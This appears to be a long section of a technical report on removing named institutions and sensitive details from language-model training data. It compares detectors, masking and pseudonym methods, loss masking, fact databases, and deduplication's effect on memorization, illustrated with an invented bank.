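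Filters can also perform poorly in languages other than English. Privacy Filter's F1 for names in Ukrainian encyclopedic text was 0.03. In OpenAI's own test on synthetic Russian text, its recall was 89 percent, so the Cyrillic alphabet alone probably doesn't explain the low Ukrainian score. A filter that worked only in English could miss a Ukrainian bank's details in Ukrainian press articles, where most of them would appear.

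### RedactionBench

Most of these benchmarks consist of short synthetic texts. To test detectors on more realistic text, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) assembled the 200 documents in *REDACTIONBENCH*, which come from eleven fields and include tax forms, medical notes and server logs. They based 101 on real documents and generated the rest. The median document has 108 marked details, compared with three to seven in three widely used synthetic benchmarks.

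Annotators sorted the details into two classes. Mandatory details, such as passwords, should always be removed. Contextual details need removing only in some cases, depending on who is sharing the document, with whom and why. For example, the figures in a quarterly financial report are harmless unless a heading marks the document as internal.

The benchmark's measure, called R-Score, gives credit for mandatory details and deducts for careless masking:

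R-Score = mandatory coverage / (number of mandatory details + contextual penalties + false-alarm penalties)

Mandatory coverage is the sum, over all mandatory details, of the fraction of each that the detector masked. There is a penalty for masking only part of a contextual detail, but none for ignoring it or masking all of it. Each separate false alarm adds 1 to the denominator, or 2 if it fills the whole gap between two marked details.

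Suppose annotators marked Corbel's account number as mandatory, and Ingrid Pask's name and the data centre's address as contextual. A detector that masked only the account number would score 1/1, or 1. If it also masked "March 2024", which nobody had marked, it would score 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. So a detector can get a perfect score while leaving in the official's name and the address, which an entity filter may most need to remove. A high R-Score is therefore good evidence that a detector handles passwords and account numbers, but weaker evidence that it would protect institutions.

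Privacy Filter had an average R-Score of 0.58, level with the best of the other small models. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, reached 0.71 when the researchers had them edit the documents as files. These included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since succeeded by newer models, so the best current score is probably higher. R-Score also deducts for false alarms, so these scores are not comparable with a recall of 98 percent.

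The researchers also asked 85 people in the United States to mask text in excerpts from some of the documents. Participants masked 89.4 percent of mandatory details and 47.7 percent of contextual details, and left 94.1 percent of the safe text unmasked. The researchers describe the contextual result as a failure to agree, but that masking rate could come either from everyone guessing or from a firm split between two groups. Other results suggest a split, since some participants masked nearly every contextual detail and others hardly any. Two participants chosen at random disagreed about 33 percent of contextual details, compared with 18 percent of mandatory ones.

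On the documents people had worked on, the best frontier model scored 0.81, ahead of 0.77 for the participants' pooled choices and 0.64 for Privacy Filter. Spotting details accurately may therefore be less of an obstacle than agreeing on which ones count. If people left to their own judgement disagree this much about personal details, they would probably disagree about a bank's credit line too. Labellers for an entity filter would need detailed written rules, like those Hsu and Berlin gave GPT-5 Mini.

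### What open corpora remove, and the cost of removing more

Developers of open training corpora generally remove much less than these tools could find. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 155 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. Its developers used pattern matching and Presidio, an open-source detection tool from Microsoft, to replace email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card numbers, IBANs and web addresses with generic substitutes. They did not remove the names of people or companies. The paragraph about Corbel would probably pass through unchanged, except perhaps for its account number.

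Their purpose was privacy, and they call the result "surface-level modifications". This step and a licence check together removed 0.08 percent of the text. They were not very worried about what remained, because much of the corpus consists of old newspapers and public records. For an entity filter, public records are a greater concern. The corpus's economics section, for instance, consists of about 60,000 European procurement notices, and such notices routinely name public bodies and their suppliers.

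Other open corpora take a similar approach. Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, uses the older patterns that Subramani and colleagues tried to improve on, which cover email addresses, US phone numbers and IP addresses. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, lists removing personally identifiable information among its compliance measures and gives privacy as the reason. Few taggers work well in more than a small fraction of those languages.

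OpenAI explained in 2025 that it drops whole sources, such as sites that aggregate personal data, before it masks anything. An entity filter could likewise drop company registers or collections of infrastructure maps, which would remove many particulars without the need to detect each one.

Subramani and colleagues say that corpus builders rely on patterns because tools such as Presidio are too slow for text on this scale. The timings in Yashwant and colleagues' experiment make it possible to check. On short texts averaging 523 characters, patterns took 0.20 milliseconds, a stripped-down tagger combined with patterns took 13.48, and Presidio took 37.59. If a token is about four characters long, a single processor core would need roughly the following times:

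| Detector | One trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 18 days | 9 months |
| Tagger with patterns | 3.3 years | 49 years |
| Presidio | 9 years | 137 years |

Developers can divide this work among as many cores as they like. With a thousand cores, Presidio would process 15 trillion tokens in about 50 days. A small academic group may not be able to afford that, but a company that can pay to train a model on so much text easily could.

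Privacy Filter would not take much computation either. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Running Privacy Filter, with its 50 million active parameters, over the whole corpus would therefore take about 0.02 percent of the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text. Using an annotator as large as the model in training would take about a third of the training computation, so it makes sense to have a large model label a sample and a small one scan the rest. The computation needed for scanning is thus a poor reason for a large developer to use only patterns. A better reason is that false alarms remove useful text.

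### How many mentions survive

Suppose a detector finds each mention of an institution with probability r, independently of the other mentions. Out of n mentions, it will miss n(1 − r) on average, and the probability that it misses none is rⁿ.

A detector with 98 percent recall would miss about 200 of 10,000 mentions of a bank. If a name appeared 50 times, the detector would miss one mention on average, and would catch all 50 with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. For an account number that appears only three times, the probability of catching every mention rises to about 94 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of catching every mention, the detector would need a recall of about 99.9 percent for the name and about 99.9995 percent for the bank. Removing every mention of a large bank is therefore unrealistic, although a few remaining mentions may do little harm if a model must encounter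 a fact many times to learn it.

The 98 percent is also generous. It was measured on personal details in synthetic text, and it counts tokens rather than whole names. A detector could therefore score well while often leaving part of a name in place. At the 49 percent that Uppala measured on financial documents, about 5,100 of the bank's 10,000 mentions would remain.

Misses are correlated. A detector that overlooks an abbreviation such as "CSB" for Corbel Savings Bank in one article will probably overlook it in the next. Misses also clustered in OpenAI's tests of awkward formatting, where Privacy Filter's recall was 63 percent when extra spaces broke up a detail and 67 percent when a number's digits were spelled out.

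Privacy Filter also had trouble with aliases. In one example, a speaker announces that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and gives the number only much later. The further the number was from the announcement, the more often Privacy Filter missed it. OpenAI suspects that the model's training data contained too few examples of this kind. The design also limits the model, because each of its eight layers can draw on only 128 tokens in either direction, so text more than 1,024 tokens away can't affect a label. Contracts use aliases in the same way when they define "the Bank" on the first page and give its account details on the tenth.

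Clustered misses can make the outcome better or worse than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose many names have 50 mentions each, and a detector's overall recall is 98 percent. If it misses only one mention of each name, an unusual alias, then every name stays in the data once. If it instead misses every mention of 2 percent of the names, then those names keep all 50 mentions and the other 98 percent are removed completely. Cohen and colleagues' detector seems closer to the second case, since its misses tended to be rare names. That would leave an obscure bank or a newly appointed official more exposed than the average recall implies.

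Famous institutions are more likely to resemble the first case, because they have more nicknames and abbreviations. If all 200 surviving mentions of a large bank call it "CSB", a model can still learn about the bank under that name. A developer should measure recall separately for each important institution and each of its aliases, because overall recall can be 98 percent even when the filter misses every use of one alias.

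## Deleting, masking or replacing what was found

Once a detector has marked the details in a document, the developer's bluntest option is to delete the whole document. That removes every particular about Corbel Savings Bank, including any the detector missed, but it also removes the sentence explaining bank runs. Most writing about banking names a bank, so deleting every such document would remove much of the economics that the filter should preserve.

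Except in sources such as company registers, it is usually better to edit the text than to delete it. The filters described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* could remove some content and redact other content.

### One paragraph, edited six ways

Suppose the detector has found every name, address and account number in the invented paragraph. The sentence on bank runs contains none of these, so the examples below leave it out. Putting the same mark in place of every detail gives:

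> [MASK], the third-largest lender in [MASK], pays other banks from account [MASK] at the central bank. [MASK], who heads the [MASK], approved an emergency credit line for the bank in March 2024. The bank runs its payment systems from a data centre at [MASK].

The grammar still shows that a single bank has the account, the credit line and the data centre. But because the marks are identical, a longer article about two banks would become very hard to follow. Placeholders with a type and a number solve this:

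> [ORGANISATION 1], the third-largest lender in [COUNTRY 1], pays other banks from account [ACCOUNT 1] at the central bank. [PERSON 1], who heads [ORGANISATION 2], approved an emergency credit line for the bank in March 2024. The bank runs its payment systems from a data centre at [ADDRESS 1].

If the article later reports that [PERSON 1] has resigned, a model can infer that the head of the regulator has left. Cohen and colleagues used labels of this kind and numbered them separately in each document. The same label can therefore stand for a bank in one document and a football club in the next, so a model doesn't learn a stable set of facts about it. Their software gave "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different labels, although both names refer to the same man. An article that switched between "Corbel Savings Bank" and "CSB" would likewise seem to describe two banks. A model trained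 this way also needs extra software to replace the names in users' questions with labels and restore the real names in its answers.

Pseudonyms produce text that reads normally:

> Halden Mutual Bank, the third-largest lender in Varrow, pays other banks from account 7730-5516-0924 at the central bank. Tomas Reyle, who heads the Varrow Banking Authority, approved an emergency credit line for the bank in March 2024. The bank runs its payment systems from a data centre at 42 Mill Lane, Fenholt.

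Here each real name has one replacement. If the software instead drew a fresh name for every mention, Ostmere would become two countries, and the second sentence might begin:

> Tomas Reyle, who heads the Dunmar Banking Authority, approved an emergency credit line for the bank in March 2024.

Replacing each name separately can make one country's regulator appear to be rescuing another country's bank. If every mention gets a different replacement, an article that named the bank Corbel twenty times would seem to be about twenty banks.

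A developer can also generalise, replacing each detail with a vaguer description that is still true:

> A regional bank pays other banks from an account at the central bank. A senior official approved an emergency credit line for the bank in the mid-2020s. The bank runs its payment systems from a data centre in a provincial town.

This is the first edit to remove the bank's rank and the month of the credit line, which could help someone recognise it. Finally, a language model can paraphrase the whole passage, as in a method from finance research called entity neutering:

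> When a large bank ran short of cash, its regulator allowed it to borrow in an emergency. The bank depended on a data centre to process its payments.

Paraphrasing can remove clues that no detector marked, such as distinctive wording. It can also introduce errors, such as a statement that the bank ran short of cash, which a reader might assume but which is not in the original.

The edits differ mainly in which facts they leave connected:

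| Operation | Facts about the bank in one document | Facts about the bank in different documents | Rank and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the document | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| [MASK] | Connected only by grammar | Separate | Kept |
| Numbered placeholders, reset for each document | Connected | Separate | Kept |
| One pseudonym for the whole corpus | Connected | Connected | Kept |
| New pseudonym for each document | Connected | Separate | Kept |
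| New pseudonym for each mention | Connected only by grammar | Separate | Kept |
| Generalisation | Connected if the text discusses only one bank | Separate | Made vague |
| Paraphrase | Depends on the rewrite | Usually separate | Usually gone |

"Separate" means only that no shared name connects the facts. A distinctive description that appears in several documents could still connect them.

### Why a pseudonym should change between documents

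If a filter always replaces "Corbel" with "Halden Mutual Bank", the model can learn as much about the bank as it would have under its real name. Suppose a newspaper reports the credit line, a planning notice describes the data centre's backup power, and a trade magazine names the company that maintains the bank's payment software. By the end of training, the model can connect all three facts to "Halden Mutual Bank". Gottesman and colleagues point to mounting evidence that models build their knowledge around the names of entities, and nothing in the training process requires those names to be real.

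The profile becomes useful to an attacker as soon as something connects Halden to Corbel. One missed alias could be enough, for instance in an article that says customers of Halden Mutual Bank know it as CSB. Replacing the account number and address with false ones as well would limit the damage, but the profile would still contain the particulars that the detector missed.

Consistent pseudonyms would also preserve the pattern of relationships, such as which banks share a software supplier and which official approved which loan. Someone who knew enough of the real relationships might be able to match the pseudonyms to the real names. *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?* (2023) uses the same kind of replacement in databases of linked facts. It gives every entity a unique random string, used throughout the dataset, and leaves the structure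 of the links intact. The study aims to separate what a model can infer using the links from what it already knew about the entities.

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed CuratorKIT, an open-source library that prepares text for fine-tuning, to give each person the same invented name throughout one training example and a new one in the next, so that nobody can link the two. They prefer realistic names to placeholders such as [PERSON], which they say corrupt a document's structure and make it harder to generate good questions and answers. The default settings cover people and bank account numbers but not companies, so Corbel would keep its name.

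CuratorKIT treats passwords and API keys differently, rejecting any example that contains one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that even with the key blanked out, a model would learn from the surrounding text what exposed credentials look like. That reasoning applies less well to Corbel's account, because the text around the number explains that banks pay each other through accounts at the central bank, and an entity filter should keep that sort of general knowledge.

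Another option is to swap details between real documents. Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, give the example of a 2015 call in which the chip maker AMD presented its results to investors. Many language models can identify AMD from the mention of a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York, even when the names of the company and its executives are masked. Greve and Sablica propose swapping the date and place with those in a similar passage from another company's call, such as late March and Texas.

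Swapping dates and places between passages doesn't change how often each one appears in the corpus. Each date moves together with its place, so the swap breaks only their connection to the event. Greve and Sablica favour swaps between passages with similar meanings, to keep the results plausible.

They designed the method for researchers who want a language model to analyse a company's text without recognising the company. It seems much less suitable for training data. If Corbel's address were swapped with another bank's, 18 Tannery Road would still appear in the corpus as the site of a bank's data centre, and the model would learn something false about the other bank. Placeholders avoid this risk, while pseudonyms carry a smaller version of it because an invented name may belong to a real institution.

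### Filtering inside the training process

Instead of editing the text, a developer can change what the model learns from it. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next:

loss = −Σ mₜ log Pr(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

In ordinary training, the loss weight mₜ is 1 for every token. Loss masking sets it to 0 for the tokens the detector flagged, so the model isn't trained to predict them but can still use them to predict later tokens. Rathi and Radford compare this with removal, which also sets mₜ to 0 but replaces each flagged token with a hidden marker, so the model never receives the original.

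The difference matters a great deal for names. If a developer applies loss masking only to "Corbel Savings Bank", the model becomes less likely to produce the name unprompted, but the name stays in its input and the model is still trained to predict what follows, including the account number. It can therefore learn facts about Corbel and output them when anyone types the name. To prevent this with loss masking, the developer has to mask the facts themselves. Replacing the name with a marker protects more than masking the name alone, because the model is then trained to predict the account number after a marker that could stand for anything.

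Loss masking is therefore better suited to preventing recitation. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) takes a similar approach with a type of model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. Identifying words are never blanked out, but the model can use them as context to fill in others. The paper argues that this context improves the predictions without creating a significant risk that the model will repeat the identifying words.

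### What removing medicine shows

Rathi and Radford tested both kinds of token filtering on medicine, with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained on educational web text. To label individual tokens as medical, they first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health and medical information". They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

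Labeling the whole corpus this way was too expensive, so a small classifier was trained on the labels. It processes text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or to computer security. Its F1 score on web text was 0.89.

With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods were more effective on larger models.

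Token filtering was also more precise than document filtering. In models with 521 million parameters, it reduced biology performance less for the same loss in medical performance. A token filter can remove a passing medical remark from an article, whereas a document filter must either keep the remark or discard the whole article.

The results depended heavily on label quality. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Marking text more aggressively could compensate if the model was large enough, but it made models somewhat worse at everything. *DETER* (2026) adds a training penalty intended to suppress medical ability. Applying the penalty to whole documents made medicine harder to relearn than applying it only to tokens labelled medical, and the paper suggests that errors in the token labels partly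 explain the difference.

This filtering removed a single topic, medicine, which has distinctive words. Named entities are scattered across every topic, and there are several reasons to expect filtering to work less well on them.

Medical knowledge is cumulative, so a model that has never learned what an artery is will get little from one sentence about bypass surgery that survives filtering. But a model can fully interpret a surviving sentence about Tannery Road using general knowledge of banks and data centres, which the filter is designed to preserve.

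The 7,000-fold figure is also an average over a lot of medical text. A model could predict that text very badly overall and still have memorized one drug dose that the filter missed many times. That would hardly matter if the aim were to stop the model from practising medicine, but an attacker may need only one fact about Corbel.

Filtering out medical text became more effective as models grew, but the reverse may be true for named entities. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn from the few examples that get through, which seems more likely with entities because larger models recall more about obscure subjects. Their filter also made models slightly worse at biology, which is close to medicine, but not at more distant subjects. Names appear in text on every subject, so the damage from a name filter's false alarms could be spread across the whole corpus.

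### Masking scattered details

Some research at OpenAI comes closer to the problem of scattered particulars. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, find details to mask by looking for text that surprises another language model, which must not have been trained on the private material. For a short window of n tokens, the surprise is

surprise = −(1/n) Σ log Pr(wⱼ | earlier text)

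where the sum covers the tokens in the window. The software masks windows above a chosen threshold from the loss. Corbel's account number would score highly, because nothing earlier in the text helps to predict its digits.

The researchers planted a hundred invented values, such as account IDs and recovery credentials, in computer code, with each value appearing in a hundred training examples. They then gave an attacker roughly the first three quarters of each value and 128 attempts to complete it. For Corbel's account, that would mean knowing the first nine digits and needing the last three. The attacker recovered the following shares of the values:

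| Training | No masking | Intermediate threshold | Strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model | 66% | 21% | 2% |
| Pretraining a 124-million-parameter model | 97% | 18% | 2% |

Masking the same number of tokens at random barely helped. OpenAI's Privacy Filter kept the models useful but did little to prevent extraction. Tyagi and colleagues note that two methods that mask the same share of the private text can still differ in risk if one leaves every occurrence of a particular value exposed. Their software addresses this by masking exact repeats of anything it has selected.

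Scattered details can be protected much better than the medical results alone suggest. In a separate fine-tuning experiment on emails from the energy company Enron, *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) reduced the extraction of personal details by 81 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 5.7 percent.

Surprise is a less promising way to find public institutions, though. The method depends on a reference model that was not trained on the details to be masked, and any good model has been trained on text about the world's large banks. The method would therefore tend to mask an obscure bank's account number but not a famous bank's headquarters. It also masks useful text that is unfamiliar to the model, and it performed best on code, where private values tend to stand out.

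False alarms do less harm in loss masking than in editing, because the masked words stay in the text and the model would have learned little from many of them anyway. Tyagi and colleagues used surprise to choose text for deletion. Their method was good at finding useless lines of code planted to manipulate a model, but on a benchmark with 82 types of personal information its F1 was at most 0.29, compared with 0.79 for a detector trained for the task. With loss masking, however, the model still sees the private values as context, so the low extraction rates found in experiments are not guaranteed.

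### Moving facts into a database

Another approach is to teach a model to look up facts. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built models, now called limited memory language models, that store many facts about entities in an external database.

The first step is to mark the facts in the training corpus. GPT-4o annotated a small set of passages, and the researchers used the results to train a smaller model to annotate the rest, about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value. In a simplified notation, the sentence about Corbel's data centre would become:

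> The bank runs its payment systems from a data centre at [look up: Corbel Savings Bank, data centre address → 18 Tannery Road, Pellworth] 18 Tannery Road, Pellworth.

During pretraining, the researchers masked the returned value, here the address, from the loss, so the model was trained to predict the query but not the value. The model was also trained to predict the second copy of the address, but it could copy that from the first. Training therefore taught it to write the right query and use the result, with little pressure to memorize the address. The researchers also discarded annotations whose queries were too hard to predict from the preceding text, since the model would have had no basis for generating them.

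The annotated facts went into a database of 54.6 million entries. When someone uses the model, it writes a query, and software finds the entry closest in meaning and inserts its value. If no entry is close enough, the software inserts "unknown".

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the system more flexible in *Co-LMLM*. Their database stores any short span of text that states a fact, even if it does not fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. The model searches the database with a list of numbers from its internal state instead of a query in words. This let them extend the database beyond Wikipedia to general web text, with up to 2.2 billion entries.

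Both groups compared their models with ordinary models of the same size, then tested their own with the database switched off. The scores below are percentages for models with 382 million parameters in the first study and 360 million in the second.

| Study | Test | Ordinary model | With database | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Accuracy of statements in biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
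| Zhao and colleagues | Completing a factual sentence | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues | Accuracy of statements in biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Feldman and colleagues | Completing a factual sentence | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Feldman and colleagues | Trivia questions | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Feldman and colleagues | Questions about obscure entities | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |

The database helps on every test, but the last column matters most for entity filtering. Without the database, the models still completed between two thirds and three quarters as many factual sentences as ordinary models. Some of this is probably guesswork. In one test item, the model has to give an Indian man's occupation, and "actor" is a reasonable guess for someone with an encyclopedia entry. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the model. The names stay in the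 text, and the model learns as usual from any fact the annotator did not mark.

Replacing names with placeholders seems to suppress much more. Cohen and colleagues' model trained on masked text scored about a ninth as high as its ordinary counterpart on similar questions, but the names in those questions were masked too.

A database's main attraction is that a developer can delete a fact after training. Both groups tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors. Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries for 5 percent of the material. On a statistical test, the resulting model was indistinguishable from one that had never trained on that material, and it lost none of its general ability. Methods that use further training to make a model forget tend to damage related knowledge.

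The test was easy in some respects. Zhao and colleagues trained an existing model with a billion parameters to use a database, then fine-tuned it on the invented authors, who could not have appeared in its original pretraining data. The researchers also assumed that the database held all the relevant facts. A real bank would appear in many documents, and the annotator would miss some of its details.

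Even so, a database would make some of the developer's work easier. People can read and search its entries, and in Feldman and colleagues' version each entry points to the document it came from. A developer who decided after training that the address of Corbel's data centre was sensitive could delete it without retraining the model, and could restore it if the deletion turned out to be a mistake. But the developer would need to find every copy. The database stores each marked span separately, so if forty documents gave the address, it could contain forty entries, and the address would remain available until all of them were deleted.

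## Deduplication and how often a fact is repeated

A detail that a filter misses does more damage if the corpus contains it many times. Most developers already deduplicate their training data, partly because repeated text wastes computing power. Deduplication doesn't require recognising sensitive details, so it could remove extra copies of a leaked document that a name detector misses. But it only removes repeated wording, so a fact stated in different words can still appear many times.

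### How software finds repeated text

Comparing every pair of passages in a corpus would take far too long. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) presents two faster methods, one for finding exact copies and one for near copies.

A suffix array is a quick way to find exact copies. The software joins all the documents into one long string and alphabetically sorts its suffixes, where a suffix is everything from a given position to the end. For the string "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other. Here "ana" is beside "anana", so "ana" must occur twice in the string. Two copies of a leaked page about Corbel Savings Bank similarly produce neighbouring suffixes that agree for hundreds of tokens. The software goes through the list once and compares each suffix with the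 next. If two suffixes share at least their first 50 tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents.

Repeats of ten tokens or fewer are very common in ordinary prose, so Lee and colleagues counted a repeat as duplication only if it was at least 50 tokens long. They had found no false matches when they checked repeats of 25 tokens by hand, and they doubled that length to be safe. Processing C4, a 350-gigabyte web corpus, took less than 13 hours on one large machine.

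Exact matching fails when small differences are scattered through a text, as on web pages that fill in a template with different names and dates. For these, Lee and colleagues used a method called MinHash. The software splits each document into overlapping runs of five words and measures how many runs two documents share:

J = runs in both documents / runs in either document

J is 1 for identical documents and 0 for documents with no run in common. To avoid calculating J for every pair, the software uses hash functions, which turn each run into an effectively random number. It applies one hash function to all of a document's runs and keeps only the smallest result. Two documents have the same smallest result with probability J, because the smallest number across both is equally likely to come from any of their runs, and the results match only if both documents contain that run.

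Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions and divided the results into 450 groups of 20. Two documents become a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that the software flags two documents as a possible match is 99.5 percent when their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.8, but 30 percent when J is 0.7 and only 0.04 percent when J is 0.5. The software then compares the possible matches directly and removes the surplus documents. Later developers have combined these methods. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compares pipelines built from suffix arrays, MinHash and Bloom filters, which are compact records of the text that the software has already seen.

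Much of the near-duplicate text that Lee and colleagues found came from templates, with only the names of places, businesses or products changed. Deduplicating such text could help an entity filter by accident. If a web directory had an almost identical page for every bank in Ostmere, deduplication might delete all but one. A developer couldn't rely on this, since the surviving page might be the one for Corbel.

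The order of name replacement and deduplication also matters. Replacing names with placeholders makes template pages more alike, so deduplicating afterwards removes more of them. Giving each document new pseudonyms has the opposite effect because it makes identical copies differ. A developer who uses pseudonyms should therefore deduplicate first.

### How copies lead to memorization

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, before and after deduplication. The original corpus was highly repetitive and contained one 61-word sentence about wedding design more than 60,000 times. The researchers generated 100,000 passages from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original corpus, 1.9 percent of the model's output consisted of passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Deduplication reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.2 percent and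 generally did not make the models worse at predicting text.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that, on average, models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing even the first few copies of a passage may therefore greatly reduce how often a model reproduces it. Lukas and colleagues also found that models leak personal details more when those details are repeated.

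Repetition might not be the only cause in these comparisons, because text that the web repeats often, such as licence notices, may also be easier to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random how often each text would appear. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted texts up to 256 times. Some of the texts were biographies of invented people, with details such as a university, an email address and a long random ID.

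When the smaller corpus contained sixteen copies of a biography, an attacker who already had the rest of the biography could infer a missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model with nearly 100 percent accuracy. An attacker who had only the person's name did much worse. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and the larger models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones.

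Timing also affected memorization. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them evenly. A developer could therefore place company registers and planning notes early in training, but this would work only for facts that did not appear again later, which rules out most facts about famous institutions.

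Inexact copies of a passage can also reinforce each other. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) continued training four small models on text that included invented 100-token passages and altered versions of them. They then tested whether each model's probabilities revealed which passages it had trained on, and calculated how large an effect each altered version had relative to an exact copy.

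A version with ten of its 100 tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. Adding a random token after every 20 tokens lowered the value only to 0.83 in the one model tested this way.

Shilov and colleagues found that such versions are common in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times word for word. On average, each also had about 4,000 versions within 14 edits. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 versions of each passage within 20 edits.

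### An account number copied 50 times

Suppose someone leaks a 100-word page that contains Corbel's account number, and 50 websites republish the page. Thirty copy it exactly. The other 20 each change ten words, evenly spaced through the page, but keep the account number.

The suffix array reduces the 30 exact copies to one, but both of Lee and colleagues' methods miss the edited copies. The edits leave no unbroken run of 50 tokens for the suffix array to match. The other method requires J to be above 0.8, but the edits alter about 50 of the page's 96 five-word runs, so J between an edited copy and the original is about 46/146, or 0.32. Changing three words would have been enough to lower J to 0.73.

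If each edited copy counts as 0.6 of an exact one, the model memorizes the page about as well as if it had appeared 13 times, which is close to the 16 copies that made the invented biographies so easy to complete. Memorization should be weaker here for two reasons. Modern training corpora are often more than a hundred times the size of Wei and colleagues' smaller corpus, which should dilute the copies. An account number also has no pattern to help a model predict it, and Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports that randomly shuffled text is harder for models to memorize word for word.

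Even so, Wei and colleagues' models learned the random IDs in the biographies. They could complete an ID when the attacker supplied all the text before it, but not when the attacker supplied only the person's name. For Corbel, this suggests that asking for the bank's account number would probably fail. Typing in most of the leaked page might work, but few people would have that much of the page without also having the number.

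A developer can do much better than deduplication by searching for the number itself, because the digits are the same in all 50 copies. Once a detector finds the number in one copy, a search can remove it from the rest, even if the surrounding words have changed. Deduplication is more useful as a backup for numbers that the detector misses in every copy.

### A port described in 10,000 articles

A model can learn a fact even if no passage stating it is repeated. Shilov and colleagues had language models paraphrase their test passages and found that a paraphrase contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorization of the original as an exact copy did, and contributed more when it shared more words with the original. But they tested memory of a particular passage, and a user asking about a bank can get the same fact from any passage that states it.

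Wei and colleagues tested memory for facts by training more models on paraphrased biographies. When the attacker had all the other details and a list of possible answers, accuracy fell from 100 to 89 percent in the larger model. When the attacker had only the name, the larger model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on many exact copies. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to retrieve with an ordinary question, at least in large enough models. The 1-billion-parameter model could not produce the details after training on paraphrases.

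Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied the same effect with real facts. For each of many thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject (such as Dante) and the answer (Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55 percent when around 10,000 did.

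To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model. It did much worse on the questions that originally had many documents. Deleting whole documents is also wasteful, since removing a few hundred facts this way took out about 30 percent of the corpus.

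Now suppose that Pellworth has Ostmere's largest port, and that 10,000 articles mention both the port and the company that runs it. About 3,000 are reprints that deduplication removes. BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, which gives these rough estimates of how often a similar model would name the company correctly:

| What the developer does | Articles left | Estimated accuracy |
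|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 55% |
| Deduplicates | 7,000 | 53% |
| Masks names with 98 percent recall, without deduplicating | 200 | 38% |
| Removes 99.9 percent of the articles | 10 | 25% |

Deduplication has almost no effect because most of the articles are original writing. Masking has a larger effect, but the model would still learn a good deal from 200 missed articles. The estimates are probably low for a current model, since BLOOM was trained on a few hundred billion tokens and developers now use many trillions.

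An attacker would be more interested in where the port keeps its control room than in the operator's name, which is hardly an operational particular. Perhaps only three of the 10,000 articles give the control room's location, and the other articles about the port would not make up for this. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the total number of documents about the subject no longer predicted accuracy.

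This is encouraging for entity filtering. RAND looked for information that was both useful to an attacker and hard to find elsewhere, and such information will usually be rare in a training corpus too. A model may learn little about the control room even without a filter, and removing two of the three articles could further reduce what it learns.

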